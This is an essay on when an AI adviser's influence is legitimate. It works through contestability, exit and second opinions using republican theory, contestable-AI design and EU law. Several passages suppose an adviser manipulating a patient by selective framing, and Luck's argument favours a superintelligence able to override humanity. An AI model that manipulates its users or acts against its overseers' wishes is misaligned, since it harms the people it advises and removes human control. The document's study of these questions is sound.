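# Contestability, exit and second opinions as conditions for legitimate influence by AI advisers

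## What the three conditions claim and why capable AI advisers put them under strain

An AI adviser is an AI system that affects the world only through people who ask it questions, hear its advice and then act. Much of the worry about such systems concerns lies and threats, which are wrong whoever uses them. But an adviser that knows far more than the person it advises can determine what that person chooses without using either. When is such influence legitimate, meaning that it does not wrong the person, whether or not it benefits them?

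Some answers hold that the influence stays legitimate only while the person can challenge it, leave the adviser, or consult someone else. These conditions, called contestability, exit and the second opinion, are older than AI. Contestability comes from republican political theory, in which Philip Pettit treated citizens' power to contest a government's actions as a test of its legitimacy. Exit comes from the study of exit and voice, which the economist Albert Hirschman began in 1970 by asking what customers and members do when a firm or an organisation gets worse. The second opinion has an earlier legal parallel in the law of undue influence, under which a court may set aside a gift or contract that grew out of a relationship of trust, and may ask whether the weaker party had independent advice.

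Suppose a patient, Ruth, has a weak spot in the wall of a major artery. Surgeons can repair it, but one patient in ten dies from the operation. If she leaves the weak spot alone, it may never trouble her, or it may burst and kill her. She asks an AI adviser what to do. It has her scans and records and draws on more medical research than any doctor could read. It recommends surgery. She asks a few questions, finds the answers sensible and books the operation, though she could not have told at any point whether the recommendation was right.

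### Advice, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

In that conversation, the adviser might have given a recommendation for Ruth to take or leave, which is advice. It might then have answered her doubts with reasons, which is persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, ties persuasion to reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. Or the adviser might have threatened to have her insurance cancelled if she refused, which is coercion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) adopts an account in which coercion of this kind leaves a person with no acceptable alternative.

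Manipulation lies somewhere among these, and philosophers disagree about where. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of Shlomo Cohen's book on manipulation, finds no good theory that defines it in terms of persuasion, deception and coercion, and raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most existing accounts into three rough groups. Some say that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, often by staying hidden. This fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but not nagging, which people notice. Others call it trickery, in which the manipulator induces a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. This does not easily cover peer pressure, which can work without any trick. Still others describe it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a physician lets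 it be known that a refusal will upset him and an intimidated patient takes the drug to avoid conflict.

All of these fit a broad working definition of manipulation as influence that wrongs a person by bypassing, subverting or exploiting their judgment. Many philosophers prefer a morally neutral definition and ask afterwards which cases are wrong. Either way, someone has to distinguish wrongful influence from acceptable influence, and Ruth's case shows how difficult that can be. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. The adviser has to give the figure one way or the other, or at least put one version first. Because this choice is unavoidable, some defenders of such "nudges" conclude that choosing the frame on purpose cannot be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the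 example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. This reply seems right, but it does not establish which deliberate framings wrong Ruth and which merely help her to understand.

### Judging the act and judging the relationship

The arguments so far all rest on judging influence by what the adviser said, how it said it and with what aim. One can also judge influence by who holds power over whom in the relationship, and on what terms.

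Judging the act is harder when the adviser is a capable AI system, partly because someone has to be able to inspect the act. An adviser could steer Ruth using only true sentences by choosing which studies to mention. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) counts this kind of filtering as deception, but to catch it Ruth would need to know what the adviser left out. Intent is also a problem, because software that tests many phrasings and keeps those that raise a target number may end up with tactics that would count as manipulative in a human, though nobody chose them to manipulate anyone. Philosophers have proposed dropping the requirement of intent, speaking of manipulation only in a looser sense, or blaming designers who took too little care, but none of these proposals is generally accepted.

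The idea of looking at the relationship is not new. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that manipulation has historically occurred where trust and unequal power meet, as between therapists and clients or doctors and patients. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan has suggested that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it breaks the terms of a relationship, which vary from one relationship to another. Gabriel and colleagues use both kinds of test. Their list of factors that affect permissibility includes the influencer's intent and how hidden the influence is, as well as the distribution of power and the expectations that come with a role. For example, a parent may be responsible for a child's self-esteem in a way that a stranger is not.

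On a stronger version of this view, a relationship can be objectionable before anyone has done anything bad in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) summarises the republican view of domination as discretionary power to interfere with someone's choices, whether or not the holder ever uses it. London and Heidari describe a dominating party as one with enough power over a person's information or circumstances that the person will choose as the party wishes, however badly the choice fits the person's own values. They argue that in such a case, whether the influence is legitimate matters more than who gains.

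Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, applies this reasoning to AI companions, products designed to act like a friend or partner. The relationship seems to involve only the user and the companion, but the company can change how the companion behaves, and the user cannot prevent or reverse the change from inside the conversation. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual role-play from its Replika app, and users described companions they had known for months or years as cold, or as a different person. In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT markedly more flattering overnight, then withdrew the change within days. Lange argues that better behaviour by the AI cannot by itself fix the problem, which is that the company holds this power from outside the relationship. The part of the argument that depends on companions imitating friendship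 does not apply to Ruth, who wanted a medical opinion, but the point about control does. A company could change how heavily her adviser weighs survival against cost between one consultation and the next, and the conversation might not reveal it.

Judging by relationships can condemn too many of them. Everyone is at times in someone else's power, and every patient depends on a doctor. Theorists of domination worry that too broad a definition makes domination an unavoidable part of social life, and so not worth complaining about. The three conditions are one way to draw a boundary, by stating what must be true of a dependence for it to be acceptable.

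### The conditions defined

An adviser's influence meets the contestability condition when the person has a real ability to challenge the advice, get a hearing, and have the advice changed if the challenge is sound. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test for decisions that rest on AI: whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. Advice differs from a decision because Ruth can disregard it without anyone's permission. But if she notices that the adviser worked from an old scan, someone or something has to look again, and a polite acknowledgment followed by the same recommendation would not be enough.

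The exit condition holds when the person can really stop relying on the adviser, with bearable hardship and an acceptable alternative. Ruth can close the window whenever she likes, but whether she has exit in this sense depends on other things, such as whether a competent doctor has time to see her before the artery bursts.

The second-opinion condition holds when the person is really able to get advice on the same question from a source that the first adviser does not control. This is a fairly weak demand because it does not specify how independent the two sources must otherwise be. They may make the same mistakes, or each may gain by covering for the other. The condition also assumes that a comparable source exists and that Ruth can reach it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) leaves open whether superintelligent advice will reach only the leaders of the AI companies or spread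 very widely.

None of these definitions mentions what the adviser said. An honest adviser would fail all three if Ruth had nobody else to ask and no way to object, and a dishonest one could meet all three. The conditions are therefore mainly a way to judge relationships rather than individual acts. The two can't be fully separated, because the reply to a challenge is itself an act, and some acts weaken the conditions. A familiar manipulative tactic is to make a person doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. She may then keep every formal right to object and never think of using it.

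### What the conditions would have to do

London and Heidari discuss a case that suggests the conditions are not always necessary. Two friends are talking on a subway platform when one of them, who wants to go uptown, absent-mindedly boards the downtown train. The other drags her off before she can object, walk away or ask anyone else. London and Heidari still think the act was justified, because the friend who intervened knew what the other would have chosen, the other was missing a fact, there was no time to tell her, and the burden on her was small compared with the consequences of the mistake. But the case depends heavily on the lack of time, and Ruth may have weeks. A more defensible claim is that the conditions are necessary when the stakes are high and there is time to provide them.

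The claim that the three conditions are sufficient is harder to believe. If Ruth's adviser lies to her about the death rate, it wrongs her even if she could easily have consulted a second adviser. At most, the conditions could suffice together with a rule about what advisers may do, such as a ban on deception. They might still help by making lies easier to detect and escape.

Whether one condition can substitute for another depends partly on practical circumstances. A second opinion can give someone grounds for a challenge, and a company that fears losing customers may listen to complaints it would otherwise ignore. But a patient whose hospital offers only one adviser cannot threaten to leave, so she may need a stronger right of challenge.

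A further question is whether the person must use the conditions or only have them available. The republican view of power seems to favour availability, since it holds that unused power can dominate, and so an unused check can presumably protect. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Freedom to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, but safety has to hold across the whole relationship. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions checks them at first, stops because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone, despite having been free to ignore the directions throughout. Oberman models reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and allows the adviser's own messages to increase it. If reliance works this way, a long run of good advice could be enough to reduce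 Ruth's ability to do without her adviser.

### Moderate and deep gaps

Ruth would also know far less than a human surgeon. She could not perform the operation or read the research unaided, but she could ask why the surgeon favours the operation, follow the main steps of the answer, and take that answer to another surgeon. This is a moderate gap, in which the weaker party could not have produced the reasons but can evaluate them, at least with help. In a deep gap, the weaker party cannot evaluate the reasons even after a full and honest explanation.

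Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws a similar distinction between "bounded" and "radical" asymmetry for governing institutions. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but the asymmetry is bounded because legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, judge the bankers' testimony and replace the people in charge. Rost sets no sharp threshold, but the asymmetry becomes radical when overseers can no longer evaluate performance well enough to keep such checks working.

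In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, provided they were warned about its limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its reasoning was hidden only because its developer claimed it as a trade secret. Rost calls this opacity, which disclosure or better tools might cure, and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where full access would not help because no human could follow the reasoning. If Ruth's adviser relies on interactions among thousands of measurements, its plain-language explanation may be a simplification whose accuracy neither she nor her doctor can check.

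Persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart when an adviser understands far more than the person it advises. If persuasion works through reasons that a person can evaluate, even the adviser's most honest argument for surgery does not quite persuade Ruth, because she cannot evaluate it. She goes along because it sounds right or because the adviser has been right before, and a skilful manipulation might feel no different to her.

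The three conditions also become harder to meet. To contest the advice, Ruth needs an objection, and she would struggle to form a sound one about the medicine. She can still object that the adviser has misjudged what she cares about, such as how she weighs an early death against years of anxiety. She also keeps the right to decide, since superior knowledge does not by itself confer authority, a point Rost takes from the philosopher David Estlund. Exit becomes less attractive, because it means turning to a doctor who may be more often wrong. And if a second opinion differs from the first, she has no good way to choose between them.

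Perhaps Ruth could judge the adviser by its results instead. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have, and to judge this they need to assess its record, not its reasoning. Rost doubts that this works when the gap between the parties is radical, because the stronger party can shape the measures others would use to judge it, and its interventions make it hard to know what would have happened without them. Rost has in mind a system that governs, where this worry is strongest. Deaths after surgery are fairly easy to count, and a hospital that compared many similar patients could learn something about the adviser even if nobody understood its reasons. Ruth could not learn this from her own case, because she will have the operation at most once.

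Under a moderate gap, the checks Rost describes fail separately, so a central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leadership. Rost's most troubling argument is that under a radical gap they weaken together, because each depends on the same ability to evaluate what the stronger party does. The three conditions look exposed to the same problem, since Ruth needs some way of telling good advice from bad whether she wants to challenge it, leave or compare it with another opinion. But Rost assumes a single superintelligent system and allows that several systems with different objectives, each checking the others, might change the result.

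## Contestability in republican political theory

Contestability has more theory behind it than exit or the second opinion. The theory is republican in a sense that goes back to Rome and is unconnected with the American party. Roman thinkers held that a slave lived in the power of a master and a free person did not. The philosopher Philip Pettit revived this idea and set it out at book length in *Republicanism* (1997), followed by further work including *Republican Freedom and Contestatory Democratization* (1999) and the book *On the People's Terms* (2012). His account covers both what freedom is and what a government must be like if its citizens are to be free. He developed it for people and states, so applying it to an AI adviser takes some care.

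### The kind master

In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law of the time gives Torvald, a successful young banker, enormous power over his wife, Nora. He dotes on her, but hardly uses it. He forbids her macaroons, which she hides in her skirts, but otherwise she does more or less as she likes. Pettit and Mantzavinos (2021) use the play in *A Dialogue on Republicanism* to ask whether Nora is free. In the dialogue, Pettit answers that she is not, because she can do as she likes only while Torvald favours her. If he turned against her, she would lose that latitude and could do nothing about it. She would be nearly free if freedom meant only that nobody interfered with her.

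Nora suffers from domination. In the dialogue's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's explanation that power is arbitrary, in this technical sense, when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Torvald may not be capricious, and may think carefully about what is good for Nora, but his power is still arbitrary because he consults his own opinion and she cannot hold him to hers.

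Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, contrasts this view with two rivals. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is unfree only when something blocks what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He therefore held that a person is free only if every door is open, including the doors they don't want to go through. Pettit agrees but thinks open doors are not enough. Suppose every door is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper lets them, so the doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control.

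The prisoner's case helps in thinking about advice. If an adviser worked on Ruth until she wanted exactly what it recommended, it would have blocked nothing she wanted, so on Hobbes's view she would still be free.

### Why consent and elections are not enough

Governments constantly interfere with people through taxes and laws, but Pettit does not think this always makes people unfree. He thinks interference dominates people only when they do not control it. The difficulty is explaining how millions of people could control a government.

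Consent is the traditional answer, but republicans have reasons to distrust it. In Pettit's account, a hindrance can reduce someone's freedom even if they welcome it. Nora presumably agreed to marry Torvald, and her agreement put no limit on what he could do afterwards. Requiring everyone's consent to every decision would avoid this problem but give each citizen a veto over everything. *Republican policing from consent to contestation*, which discusses the police in Britain and the United States, argues against treating public approval as the main standard for policing. It proposes instead that people subject to police discretion should be able to contest how officers use it. A majority may approve of a practice that affects only other people.

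Elections give citizens a more continuous say than a single act of consent does. Political scientists commonly define democracy as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers, though according to Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, the word acquired this purely electoral sense only in the middle of the nineteenth century. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, explains why elections fall short by distinguishing two errors a government can make. A false negative is a failure to notice a policy that the public's shared reasons support. A false positive is a policy that appears to have this support but really serves a faction. Elections are fairly good at preventing false negatives, since candidates compete to find policies that voters will like, but they are much worse at preventing false positives. A majority can vote for its own advantage,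 insiders can slip their interests into policies that get little scrutiny, and a government can steer money to the districts where the next election will be close.

Pettit's remedy is to make citizens the editors of the law as well as its authors. They author it collectively and indirectly, by choosing the representatives who write it. To act as editors, any person or group that thinks a law serves a faction must be able to challenge it, with some prospect of having it changed.

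A newspaper editor controls what appears in the paper in three ways. She rejects or amends some articles, writers tone down others because they know what she will object to, and she shares responsibility for the ones she leaves alone because she could have stopped them. Pettit calls these interventional, inhibitory and virtual control. Only interventional control requires her to do anything, which is the republican case for thinking that a check can protect people who never use it. If the government would have acted differently had citizens objected, their silence is part of why it acted as it did.

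### A basis, a channel and a forum

A challenger needs a basis for the challenge, so the government has to give reasons for its decisions. For Pettit, these must be considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to public policy, such as general prosperity or the hardship a measure will cause people in rural areas. "It benefits my side" does not qualify. Without stated reasons, a citizen can say that she dislikes a decision, but she cannot show that it fails by the government's own standards.

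She also needs a channel for complaints, such as a public consultation before the decision, or an appeal or a letter to an ombudsman (an official who investigates grievances against public bodies) afterwards. And there has to be a forum that can hear the complaint and decide it. Pettit insists that this forum be separate from the body that made the decision, on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. Otherwise the challenge will not be a real test, and those who bring it will have no reason to trust the result.

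None of this guarantees that the challenger wins. Pettit's tough-luck test, which Axtmann (2019) discusses in *Freedom and Political Form*, requires that people who lose be able to regard the decision as bad luck, much like a misfortune in nature, and not as the work of a hostile will. Axtmann objects that the losers in real democracies are often the people who had the least power to begin with, and that this should not be called luck.

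### Objections to contestatory democracy

The same concern applies to contesting, which takes time, confidence and often money. Axtmann cites research showing that less affluent and less educated people take part in politics less, and that organised interests are even less likely to represent them. Pettit describes one cause of such imbalances when discussing lobbying. If a proposal helps many people slightly and hurts a few badly, the few have more reason to organise and find it easier. Pettit treats this as a defect of electoral politics, but it seems just as likely to affect who brings complaints.

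The best reply in Pettit's work is that a good system makes many complaints unnecessary. Newspapers give their writers guidelines as well as having editors to catch faults. In government, the equivalents of those guidelines are constitutional limits, consultation before decisions, and independent officials such as auditors. To include people who would not turn up to an ordinary consultation, Pettit recommends the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of perhaps three hundred people meet, receive information, discuss the issue, and then give their views. These arrangements protect people who would never file a complaint, but they work best against abuses that somebody has foreseen. The unequal ability to complain therefore still matters a good deal when something new goes wrong.

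Another objection is that the forum may itself dominate. Pettit would hand many decisions to courts, commissions and expert boards because politicians have a stake in the outcomes. In criminal sentencing, for example, a single horrific crime can push politicians to compete over who is harsher, even when a lenient system is working well. Pettit calls the experts on such bodies "indicative" representatives, meaning that their decisions indicate what the citizens would decide in their place. Axtmann asks why anyone should believe this. The citizen has not instructed the experts, who are deliberately insulated from popular demands, yet she is supposed to recognise their reasoning as her own.

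Pettit answers that such bodies should have precise briefs and work in public, and that parliament should keep ultimate control at arm's length. Electoral commissions, for example, have to justify the voting district boundaries they draw under strict guidelines that all the parties have accepted, and they can expect an outcry if they fail. But if a court hears complaints against everyone else, it is still unclear who hears complaints against the court. Pettit's general solution is to have no final forum and to divide power among bodies that check one another. His *Dispersing Power within the State* defends this arrangement against the charges that it leaves the state without a centre of sovereignty, weakens the people's control and leads to gridlock. Dividing power this way is a reasonable answer to the regress, provided the bodies really are separate and do not share an interest in protecting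 each other.

Some critics think contesting is a poor substitute for ruling. Axtmann argues that Pettit's account of democracy leaves out the people as an actor that could transform anything, and traces this to a tradition, running from Cicero to James Madison, that feared the crowd. Republicans make the complaint too. Democratic Audit (2014) lists John McCormick's "Machiavellian democracy" beside Pettit's theory as a republican account, and McCormick, who thinks republics need stronger protection from their own elites, would give ordinary citizens bodies of their own with powers such as a veto. Pettit's defence is that a large population is not an agent with a single will. Voters deciding one issue at a time, for example, might well choose both lower taxes and higher spending. This is a good argument against government by referendum, but it is less effective against McCormick, since a small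 assembly of citizens can notice a contradiction and fix it.

This last objection matters much less for advice. Ruth does not have to fight for a share in the decision about her operation, because the adviser only makes a proposal and she decides whether to accept it. The other two objections apply almost unchanged. A nervous or badly informed patient will challenge an adviser less often than a confident one. And a company could claim for its product what Pettit claims for expert boards, that it recommends what Ruth would choose if she knew enough.

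### Does the argument apply to advisers?

An AI adviser cannot fine Ruth or lock her up, and she is free to ignore everything it tells her. The republican argument therefore applies to the adviser only if advice can be a form of interference.

Pettit recognises three ways of hindering a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a worse one by attaching a penalty, and misrepresenting it. Misrepresentation covers both deception and the manipulation of how a person perceives or understands the option. An honest recommendation does none of these things. It is closer to an offer that Ruth can refuse, which in Pettit's account adds an option and leaves the existing ones unchanged. But if the adviser exaggerates the chance that her artery will burst, it misrepresents the option of waiting. That is interference even if she would have chosen surgery anyway, because Pettit requires every option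 to be open, including those she would not choose. Hobbes, by contrast, counted only hindrances that prevent a choice, and several contemporary philosophers still defend that part of his view.

It is harder to say whether an adviser dominates someone merely by being able to manipulate her. Suppose that the adviser's maker earns money from operations, and that the adviser would have frightened Ruth if she had leaned towards waiting. She leans towards surgery, so it tells her only the truth. Pettit would count this as active control, because the hindrance was ready and her choice merely failed to trigger it. That seems right, since Ruth got honest advice only because she already favoured surgery.

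An adviser with no stake in the operation and no disposition to mislead her could still do so if it (or its maker) wanted to. The doorkeeper example suggests that she is dominated even then. But if so, anyone who listens to a person capable of lying convincingly is also dominated, including anyone who asks a pharmacist a question.

Two features of Pettit's theory help to limit this conclusion. First, in a passage that Axtmann quotes, Pettit describes the dominating party as able to interfere "at little cost", but a surgeon who lies to Ruth risks being caught by another surgeon and could lose both a lawsuit and a career. Second, domination comes in degrees. Manipulation also requires me to believe something, whereas a doorkeeper can shut the door whatever I think of him. So it is more accurate to say that an unused ability to manipulate dominates Ruth to the extent that she would fall for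 it, would not find out in time, and could not penalize the manipulator. With a pharmacist, these conditions usually hold only to a limited degree. They may all hold to a large degree when the adviser knows far more than she does, and the adviser's good character does nothing to change that.

For Pettit, domination also requires another agent, individual or corporate, whose will the person is subject to, so bad weather cannot dominate anyone. If the AI adviser is not an agent, the power belongs to the company that can retrain it, as in Lange's argument about AI companions. Ruth's ignorance of medicine is not domination either. It limits what she can do, though Pettit adds that such limits are doubly objectionable when they make it easier for others to dominate. If the adviser sincerely recommends the wrong treatment, she has been unlucky but not dominated, and the tough-luck test is satisfied.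 Republican theory therefore doesn't cover one good reason for wanting to be able to challenge advice, which is that it may be mistaken.

The remaining question is whether a basis, a channel and a forum would cure this domination by giving Ruth control over her adviser's power. Parts of this apply easily to her case. Because the operation is her own affair, the basis has to be her priorities as she states them, rather than reasons that a whole society shares. The channel could be a complaint to the hospital. The forum has to be separate from the adviser, so asking the same system to look again does not count, and asking another product from the same company may not either.

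The analogy with editing weakens if Ruth cannot follow the medical reasoning. An editor's silence suggests that an article is acceptable because she has read it and could have spotted its faults. Ruth would then be like an editor whose writers work in a language she does not know. Such an editor may keep the formal power to reject a piece, but her silence no longer shows that the piece was acceptable, and the writers have little reason to fear her. She loses both virtual and inhibitory control unless somebody else can read for her.

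Contestation also catches only one of the two errors. It works like an editor, who can reject a bad article but can't print a good one that nobody has written. If the adviser never mentions a gentler procedure that would suit Ruth better, she has no statement to challenge. In politics, Pettit leaves this kind of error to elections, where rivals have an incentive to propose what the government has missed. The right to challenge a single adviser doesn't bring out missed options in this way. The closest equivalent would be several advisers competing for Ruth's attention, but republican theory offers less guidance here. Most people will get their AI advisers in a market, and in the dialogue with Mantzavinos, the student who argues with Pettit identifies domination in markets as an important gap in republican thought.

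### Sparrow, Luck and the benevolent superintelligence

Sparrow applies the kind-master argument to the extreme case of superintelligent AI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Much of the later work on the dangers of superintelligence has asked how to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Making a superintelligence friendly would change its aims but not its power over us, so it would still dominate us. Sparrow therefore disputes the premise that power used only in our interests cannot dominate us.

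Designers could try to make the system ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a legislature. Sparrow grants that AI can be useful in this way but does not think this solves the problem. For power to be compatible with freedom, its holder must listen to reasons and must also face a check if those reasons fail to convince. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, and if they are right, it would listen to us only as long as it chose to. Sparrow argues that the system would have to be unable to act against us, and that a guarantee that it will never want to harm us is not enough. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build in such a limit, and points out that permanently fixing the system's motives would be dangerous if its idea of our interests drifted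 away from ours. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Nobody could do that with a superintelligence. The test is less helpful with advisers, because it detects domination partly through how people feel. Ruth may find her adviser friendly and patient and feel no need to flatter it, but she would learn nothing from that about what it could do to her.

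*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) restates Sparrow's argument as a series of premises: we should want to be free; if so, we should not want anything to dominate us; and if we should not want to be dominated, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then replaces the AI with God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being whose goodness follows from those properties. Every reason for thinking that the AI would dominate us seems to apply to God as well. God would have the power to interfere with us, however kind God was, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, but many people who value freedom hope that God does.

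Luck therefore rejects the premise that we should want to be free without qualification. Luck keeps the premise that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, having found no relevant difference between the two cases. Luck describes two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one, a superintelligence that cannot act against our interests lets the attacks happen. In the other, the superintelligence can act against our interests, and stops us. The second future is plainly better, although the machine in it dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so. The other example is parenting, where the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children are better off with parents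 who have some power to dominate them, because removing that power would deprive them of the care and intimacy they need.

Luck's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that freedom outweighs everything else, but it does less to justify a dominating adviser. In the alien example, the interference protects third parties from a massacre, which most republicans would welcome. Ruth's decision puts mainly her own life at risk, so the example doesn't justify manipulating her for her own good. Parenting is closer to her situation, but Luck expressly declines to argue that a superintelligence's relation to adults is like that of parents to their children. The reply also depends on the dominator being of the right kind. The thought experiment stipulates this, but Luck admits to having no great confidence that a real system would be. People living under one would need some way to find out, and if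 they couldn't challenge it, they would have to trust that it was good, as Nora does with Torvald.

An adviser is less formidable than the system Sparrow fears, because people would not need to overthrow it, only to stop following its advice. Sparrow's argument therefore applies to advisers only where people can no longer do so in practice, whether because their own judgment has weakened through disuse, as in Oberman's model of reliance, or because the doctors and relatives they might have turned to all consult the same system.

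## Contestable AI as a design and legal requirement

Pettit demands a basis, a channel and a forum, but does not say how to build them into software. Designers, computer scientists and lawyers have worked on this since about 2017 under the name contestable AI. Nearly all their work concerns systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, so it needs some adapting before it can help Ruth.

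An early example was a tool that graded psychotherapists on how they delivered therapy. Its designers, Hirsch and colleagues, worried in 2017 that employers might use such grades crudely, and wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that Hirsch and colleagues recommended testing the system for accuracy, showing how it reached its grades and how confident it was, training its users, and monitoring it for systematic faults. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli developed a similar idea for the professions, arguing that professionals who can question and correct a system's reasoning will feel that they share responsibility for the results.

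These proposals assume an expert who can recognise a mistake. In 2019 Almada focused instead on the people affected by the decisions, who may know nothing about the subject. Almada argued for "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of those people helps to design the system, because an appeal after a decision comes too late to be the only protection.

Contestability also differs from what some computer scientists call recourse. A bank gives a rejected borrower recourse when it tells her how much more she would have to earn, but this assumes that its decision was correct. She may want to argue that the bank misread her income. Similarly, an adviser might tell Ruth that it would recommend waiting if the weak spot in her artery were smaller, but that doesn't give her a way to dispute the measurement.

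### Features and practices

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, describe contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". In an earlier review of the research, they proposed a framework of five features for the system and six practices for the people who develop and run it.

Built-in safeguards limit what the system can do on its own. The bank might run each refusal through a second system that another organisation controls, and send the file to a member of staff whenever the two results differ. Interactive control lets people change the result or the information behind it. A loan officer could override the refusal, or Joan could add a fact that the form didn't cover.

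The bank should tell Joan that it has made a decision, how she can challenge it, and why the decision went against her. It should also justify the decision by giving her a reason to think it was a good one. "Your career break lowered your score" explains the refusal but gives no reason why a bank should hold a career break against anyone.

Joan should then be able to request a human review. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and information beyond what the system supplied. The reviewer must also answer her argument as well as record it. She may send a representative or join others whom the system treated the same way. The remaining feature, tools for scrutiny, lets outsiders examine the system as a whole. The bank could publish documentation of the training data, or figures comparing the system's decisions with those of human loan officers.

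The development practices begin before the system exists, when the bank can assess whom it might harm and refuse to accept a product that people cannot contest. The bank can also bring borrowers into arguments about what should count as a good credit risk, perhaps through a panel chosen like a jury. Researchers call this "agonistic" development, because it treats conflict as useful, and they warn that a single consultation can easily end up being just for show. For quality assurance, the bank might test the model during development on groups of applicants who differ in some relevant way. After launch, it might watch for unfair patterns of refusal and treat appeals as evidence of faults. It can reduce the remaining risks by teaching its loan officers what the system does badly. It can also allow third-party oversight by letting a regulator inspect a model that it keeps secret from the public.

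This framework is a collection of proposals, and Alfrink and colleagues note that nobody has validated it and that it lacks examples practitioners could readily apply. There is also some evidence that appeals channels can be of little use. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation of their content. Many of those who appealed had trouble, often because the platform did not explain how to start an appeal or never replied.

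### Changing an output by argument

If Joan does get a hearing, a good objection must be able to change the result. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements for this. The system must be able to explain itself, the challenger must have grounds for the challenge, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to correct any fault the challenge exposes, which the paper calls redress. Leofante and colleagues object that explanations designed for recourse give people no chance to ask follow-up questions and don't show the steps that led to the output.

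They use the example of a bank with three rules. An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get the loan, and nobody else does. Joan has a job but once took a break, so the system refuses her.

She would not strictly need an explanation to object to the refusal itself. To object to the reasoning, she would need to see the rules the system applied to her. A list of the facts that counted most would show that the break mattered, but not that the bank treats any break as a gap in employment. A regulator who suspected the whole model of bias against parents would need to know how it treats everyone.

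Computational argumentation, the branch of AI that Leofante and colleagues favour, represents information as arguments that attack or support one another. Under one common rule, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if each of its attackers is in turn attacked by an argument that stands. Joan's case might contain these arguments:

- **Grant:** the bank should lend to Joan, because she has a job.
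- **Gap:** it should not, because her employment has not been continuous. This attacks Grant.
- **Training:** her employment does count as continuous, because she took the break for training that her employer encouraged. This attacks Gap.

At first the system has only Grant and Gap. Nothing attacks Gap, so it stands, Grant falls, and the system refuses the loan. Joan then submits Training with a letter from her employer. Nothing attacks Training, so it stands and Gap falls. Grant now stands, and the system approves the loan. If the bank showed that the letter referred to a different year, this argument would defeat Training, Gap would stand again, and the system would refuse the loan again.

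Redress can go further than Joan's own case. The bank could rewrite its rule on continuous employment to allow for training or parental leave, which would help later applicants who never think of objecting.

This account shows clearly how an objection can have an effect, but it requires a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the system actually reached its output. Otherwise Joan may defeat an argument that played no part in the decision. Somebody also has to check that her letter is genuine. The method also favours whoever can produce more arguments. Ruth's adviser has read far more medicine than she has, and might always find another reply. Leofante and colleagues do allow the challenger to be another AI system, which earlier work had mostly not considered. They present their proposal as a research direction and expect a complete working system to need considerable engineering.

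### What European law grants

In the European Union, some of this is already a legal right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented and those necessary for a contract with them. For these two exceptions, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view, and "to contest the decision". Lyons and colleagues report that official guidance points to an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, without specifying how it should work. An internal review falls short of the separate forum that Pettit insists on.

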